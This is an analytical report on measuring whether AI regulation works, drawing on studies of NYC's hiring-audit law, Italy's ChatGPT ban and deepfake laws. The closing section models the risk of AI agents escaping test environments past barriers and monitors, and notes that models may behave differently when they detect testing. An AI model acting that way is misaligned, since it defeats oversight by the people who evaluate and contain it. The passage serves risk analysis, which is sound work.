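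Collisions involving driverless cars are much better recorded. California makes companies that test these cars on public roads report collisions, and it has figures for the miles driven, so researchers can calculate collisions per mile. By contrast, the news-based database contains only 75 driverless-car incidents from more than ten years, with an average reporting delay of 170 days. A study that used this database to count incidents in the first few months after a new rule would miss many of them and might wrongly conclude that the rule had reduced them.

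Few other AI systems have mandatory records. According to Mengesha and colleagues, only the EU, California and New York had passed laws on reporting AI incidents by May 2026. The EU's reports go to several bodies, none of which is required to combine or publish them.

### Signs of compliance in 480 incidents

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, used the same database to look for compliance. They started with 1,365 records, kept those from 2020 to 2026 and removed deliberate misuse, misinformation, scams and copyright disputes, which left 480 incidents. They checked each one against nine provisions: two from the EU's AI Act, two from the GDPR and five from a voluntary framework by NIST, the US standards agency.

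The coding was automatic and relied heavily on keywords. For example, a mention of a recall or a shutdown in a report counted as a sign that the company had withdrawn the system.

| Provision | Result |
|---|---|
| AI Act: monitoring a system after release | No sign in 77.1% of incidents |
| AI Act: reporting serious incidents | No sign in 82.9% of the incidents it would cover |
| NIST: continuous monitoring | Signs in 9.4% |
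| NIST: withdrawing a system | Signs in 57.5%, mostly after harm had occurred |
| GDPR as a whole | Too little evidence to judge 92.2% of the 219 relevant incidents |

Of the 24 incidents that companies found through their own monitoring, 21 (87.5%) showed signs of full or partial compliance with the AI Act's monitoring duty, compared with 24 (5.3%) of the 456 that journalists, users and other outsiders found. Mumtaz and colleagues conclude that internal monitoring may be the most effective measure, but they warn that well-run companies may be better at both monitoring and compliance.

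Much of this gap probably comes from the coding. The researchers judged whether a company had monitored its system partly by how the incident came to light, so an incident found by the company's own monitoring already counted as evidence of monitoring.

A second problem is that the study includes only failures that became public. A company that monitors its systems well may fix a fault before any journalist hears of it, and that fault never enters the database. The study therefore cannot show whether companies that monitor their systems have fewer failures.

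The study by Mumtaz and colleagues also does not test the AI Act. The monitoring duty applies to high-risk systems, and a July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for those systems to 2 December 2027 and, for some, to August 2028. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, so an incident from 2021 could not have violated it. Mumtaz and colleagues also suggest that binding rules appear to work better than voluntary ones, but they found high alignment with NIST's voluntary framework in 48.8% of incidents and signs of compliance with the AI Act's monitoring duty in only about 9%. Neither figure is strong evidence about the rules, because a news report is far more likely to mention a shutdown than a monitoring plan.

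The results are more useful as a baseline. If someone repeated the same coding in 2029 and found many more signs of monitoring, that would be weak evidence that the law had changed what companies do.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023, so researchers could study a rule that was already in force. It covers employers whose software largely decides which applicants advance. These employers must have the software independently audited every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants.

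The audit compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the "impact ratio" for women is 40/50, or 0.8. US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish one far below 0.8 and still comply.

In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found audits posted by 18 employers and notices to applicants posted by 13. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent New York City employers as a whole.

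The other employers may have been complying with the law. Some may not use such software, and the law lets employers decide whether their software has enough influence on decisions to be covered. Of the 26 that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used the software elsewhere but had chosen not to use it for jobs in New York. The law changed that company's conduct, but whether applicants were treated more fairly depends on how fair its human recruiters are.

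A longer search found more audits, but still very few. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) had located 116 by November 2024, covering about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. An industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law, but it would be surprising if nearly all of it did.

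Only nine of the 386 published ratios that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8, which looks reassuring. But auditors told other researchers that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer with a bad result has a good reason to withhold it, because a discrimination case can cost much more than the maximum fine, which Wright and colleagues put at $547,500 a year.

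Missing data can also hide a bad result. Suppose, in the example above, another 60 women left the question about sex blank and the software advanced 12 of them. The true selection rate for women would be 52 out of 160, or 32.5%, and the ratio would be 0.65 instead of 0.8. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for missing answers, they found that the ratios for many tools could fall below 0.8.

In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit that called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The responsible city department had checked 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem, while the state's auditors checked the same 32 and identified at least 17 potential problems. The department relied on complaints to find violations, but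 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. It has agreed to most of the recommended changes.

These studies measured paperwork and enforcement, not discrimination. Researchers could have measured discrimination by sending matched fictitious applications to employers in New York and a similar city before and after July 2023. If the gap in employers' responses to equally qualified men and women had narrowed only in New York, the law would have been a plausible cause.

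### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 came much closer to an experiment, because it was sudden and neighbouring countries kept access. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared about 1,800 software developers in Italy with 6,400 in Austria and France. All of them used GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. GitHub records the time of every action.

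In the first two working days of the ban, Italian developers who belonged to a company or other organisation were about half as likely to publish a new version of their software, a drop of 1.2 percentage points from a base of 2.4%. The researchers found no clear difference over the next three working days. They think the developers lost time looking for ways around the ban and then found them.

The 50% figure is imprecise, since the published margin of error means the fall could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 91%. The researchers also measured other kinds of activity and studied developers with no listed organisation separately. Of the 16 main estimates, only this one was statistically significant, and 16 independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 56% chance of producing at least one false alarm. New versions were the researchers' preferred measure, which makes the result more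 credible, but a later study, *Beyond Code* (2025), estimated a much smaller fall in productivity, 8.7%. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) points out that developers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology. Losing all AI tools might have had a larger effect.

There is better evidence that people tried to get around the ban. A virtual private network (VPN) makes a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day, Google searches about VPNs in Italy, measured on a scale of 0 to 100, were 52 points higher than the researchers' model predicted. Use of Tor bridges, which hide a connection from filters, was about 9% higher over the week. *Beyond Code* reports that VPN searches returned to normal after the ban ended.

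None of this evidence measures harm. The Italian regulator was worried about personal data, but the researchers didn't try to count how many people's privacy the ban protected. The ban did lead OpenAI to change its product. Determined users can quickly get around a location-based ban, a finding that is useful for assessing other limits on access. Criminals have more reason to do so than office workers. VPNs would not have helped users get around the Fable 5 shutdown, because it applied everywhere.

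### Laws against sexual deepfakes

In April 2025, the US Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images, including those made with AI, without consent. A week later, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for such images, closed because a service provider had dropped it.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied activity on three other sites until the end of September 2025. To estimate how much deepfake activity there would have been without these events, they compared each site's deepfake section with a synthetic control. This is a mixture of the site's sections for other kinds of pornography, weighted so that it closely followed the deepfake section before the vote. Any gap that opened after the vote is the estimated effect.

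| Site | Section | Change in weekly posts, relative to the synthetic control |
|---|---|---|
| Website A | Deepfakes | +737 |
| Website B | AI-generated | +103 |
| Website B | Fakes | No significant change |
| Website B | Celebrities | No significant change |
| 4chan | Adult requests | +3,294 |

In a sample of 1,000 requests on 4chan, 86% were for sexual deepfakes, and most seemed to target private individuals such as classmates and colleagues.

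This is good evidence that passing the law and losing a major site did not stop the trade. It is much weaker evidence that these events made the trade grow, which the study claims in places. The method assumes that deepfakes would otherwise have followed the trend for other pornography, but AI image tools were improving quickly that year. Activity on Website A also began to rise in March, before the vote. Users displaced from MrDeepfakes cannot explain most of the increase unless that site had become far busier by the end, since it averaged only about 130 posts a week over its seven years, based on the study's figures.

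The law's criminal provisions applied from May 2025, but platforms had a year to build systems for removing images within 48 hours of a complaint, according to Biometric Update's *Congress, states crack down on AI sexual deepfakes*. The study ended eight months before that deadline, and the researchers saw no sign of removals on any of the three sites. The study therefore shows how users responded to the announcement of the law, before most of the means of enforcing it existed.

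The EU's ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, targets the apps that make sexual images rather than the people who publish them. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) maps the services that help people find such apps, including search engines, advertisers and app stores. The big app stores removed dozens of the apps after press coverage, so pressure on a few large companies can reduce the number of apps available.

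The ban began in every member state on the same day, so researchers can't compare early and late adopters within the EU. They could instead compare the EU with countries such as Switzerland, if they have data from before December. They could count how many of these apps open from an internet address in each place, then track visits and downloads. They could also send the same requests to general chatbots from EU and non-EU addresses. If the apps disappeared in the EU but not in Switzerland, the ban would have reduced supply. To find out whether fewer people were being abused, researchers would also have to ask potential victims, for example through repeated school surveys.

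*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted almost 35,000 models adapted to imitate particular people, which had been downloaded nearly 15 million times. Nobody can recall those copies, so even a well-enforced ban may take years to have its full effect.

### How to design a sound test

American states adopted deepfake laws at different times, which gives researchers a better chance of measuring whether the laws reduce harm. California, Texas and Virginia were the first, in 2019 (Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo, 2025, *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States*). Michigan became the 48th in August 2025 (404 Media, *Almost Every State Has Its Own Deepfakes Law Now*). Researchers can measure how harm changed in states just before and after they adopted a law, and compare that with the change over the same period in states that did not yet have one. National changes, such as better image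 generators, affect both groups and largely cancel out.

The numbers in this example are invented.

| | State with a new law | State without one |
|---|---|---|
| Victims, before and after | 200, then 330 | 200, then 420 |
| Users of image generators, before and after | 1 million, then 2 million | 1 million, then 2 million |
| Victims per 100,000 users, before and after | 20, then 16.5 | 20, then 21 |

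The number of victims rose in both states, so a raw count would suggest that the law had failed. The estimated effect on the rate is

(16.5 − 20) − (21 − 20) = −4.5 victims per 100,000 users

which is about a fifth fewer than expected without the law.

When calculating the rate of harm, it is safer to divide by something the law hardly affects, such as all users of image generators. If the researcher divided by users of "undressing" apps and the law drove half of them away, the number of victims could halve while the rate stayed the same. Good usage figures are rare. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues had to rely on how many people had bookmarked eight software projects on GitHub, which mostly reflects programmers' interest. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving up on an estimate if the top of its plausible range is more than a hundred times the bottom.

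The researcher should publish the main outcome measure and the method before seeing the data. Otherwise, the researcher may be tempted to try 16 measures and report only the one that changed. Police reports would be a poor measure because victims are more likely to go to the police once the conduct is a crime, so a law that reduced the harm could appear to increase it. Anonymous surveys with the same questions every year avoid much of this problem.

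Even a careful comparison of states would have weaknesses. Some legislatures act after a scandal, when reports are unusually high and likely to fall anyway, so states with and without a law should show similar trends before it passes. The state laws also differ, and some cover only election material. An image made in Ohio can humiliate someone in Michigan, so a state's law may have effects outside its borders. The federal law has applied everywhere since May 2025, so the cleanest comparisons come from earlier years.

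A regulator can get stronger evidence by randomizing. New York's city department, for example, could inspect every employer in random order and compare hiring at those already inspected with hiring at those still waiting. This would measure the effect of inspections, not of the whole law, but it would help the department decide how to fund them.

### Why catastrophes need different evidence

Counting events doesn't work for catastrophes, because AI has not yet caused one and nobody wants to wait for a sample. If *n* years pass without a catastrophe and the yearly chance is constant, the highest yearly chance that fits this record at 95% confidence is

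p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

With no catastrophe in the four years since ChatGPT's release, the 95% upper confidence limit on the annual probability of one is 53%. It would take about 298 years without a catastrophe to bring that limit below 1%. The four years so far are therefore consistent with both a very safe technology and an extremely dangerous one, so they cannot show whether a safety law helped.

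Analysts look instead at near misses, such as the Hugging Face attack, which are more common and may share causes with worse incidents. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* argues that current rules do not reliably uncover these cases or ensure independent investigations. For example, OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack, but the EU does not require an outside investigation. A rise in near misses is also hard to interpret because better monitoring finds more of them.

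Controlled tests also provide evidence. Testers can give a model the same dangerous tasks with and without a safeguard and compare how often it completes them. This measures the safeguard's effect in the laboratory, and a law requiring the safeguard should have some of the same effect. But a capable model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

A risk model combines such measurements. Suppose AI agents try to escape from a company's test environment 100 times a year. The barriers fail in 5% of attempts, monitors miss 20% of the escapes, and one missed escape in 1,000 causes a catastrophe. The expected number of catastrophes is

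100 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.001 a year

or one in a thousand years. A rule that cut the monitors' misses to 5% would reduce it to one in 4,000 years.

Testing can provide rough values for the first three numbers, but the last is a guess. If one missed escape in ten led to catastrophe, the original risk would be one in ten years. The steps may be linked, since a model capable enough to get through the barriers may also be good at avoiding monitors. Analysts often ask several experts for the missing numbers, and their answers can differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

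A developer can build a safety case from these pieces, and a regulator can challenge each step and demand more evidence where the argument is weak. Because the developer chooses which dangers to include, an outside reviewer also has to look for any it left out.
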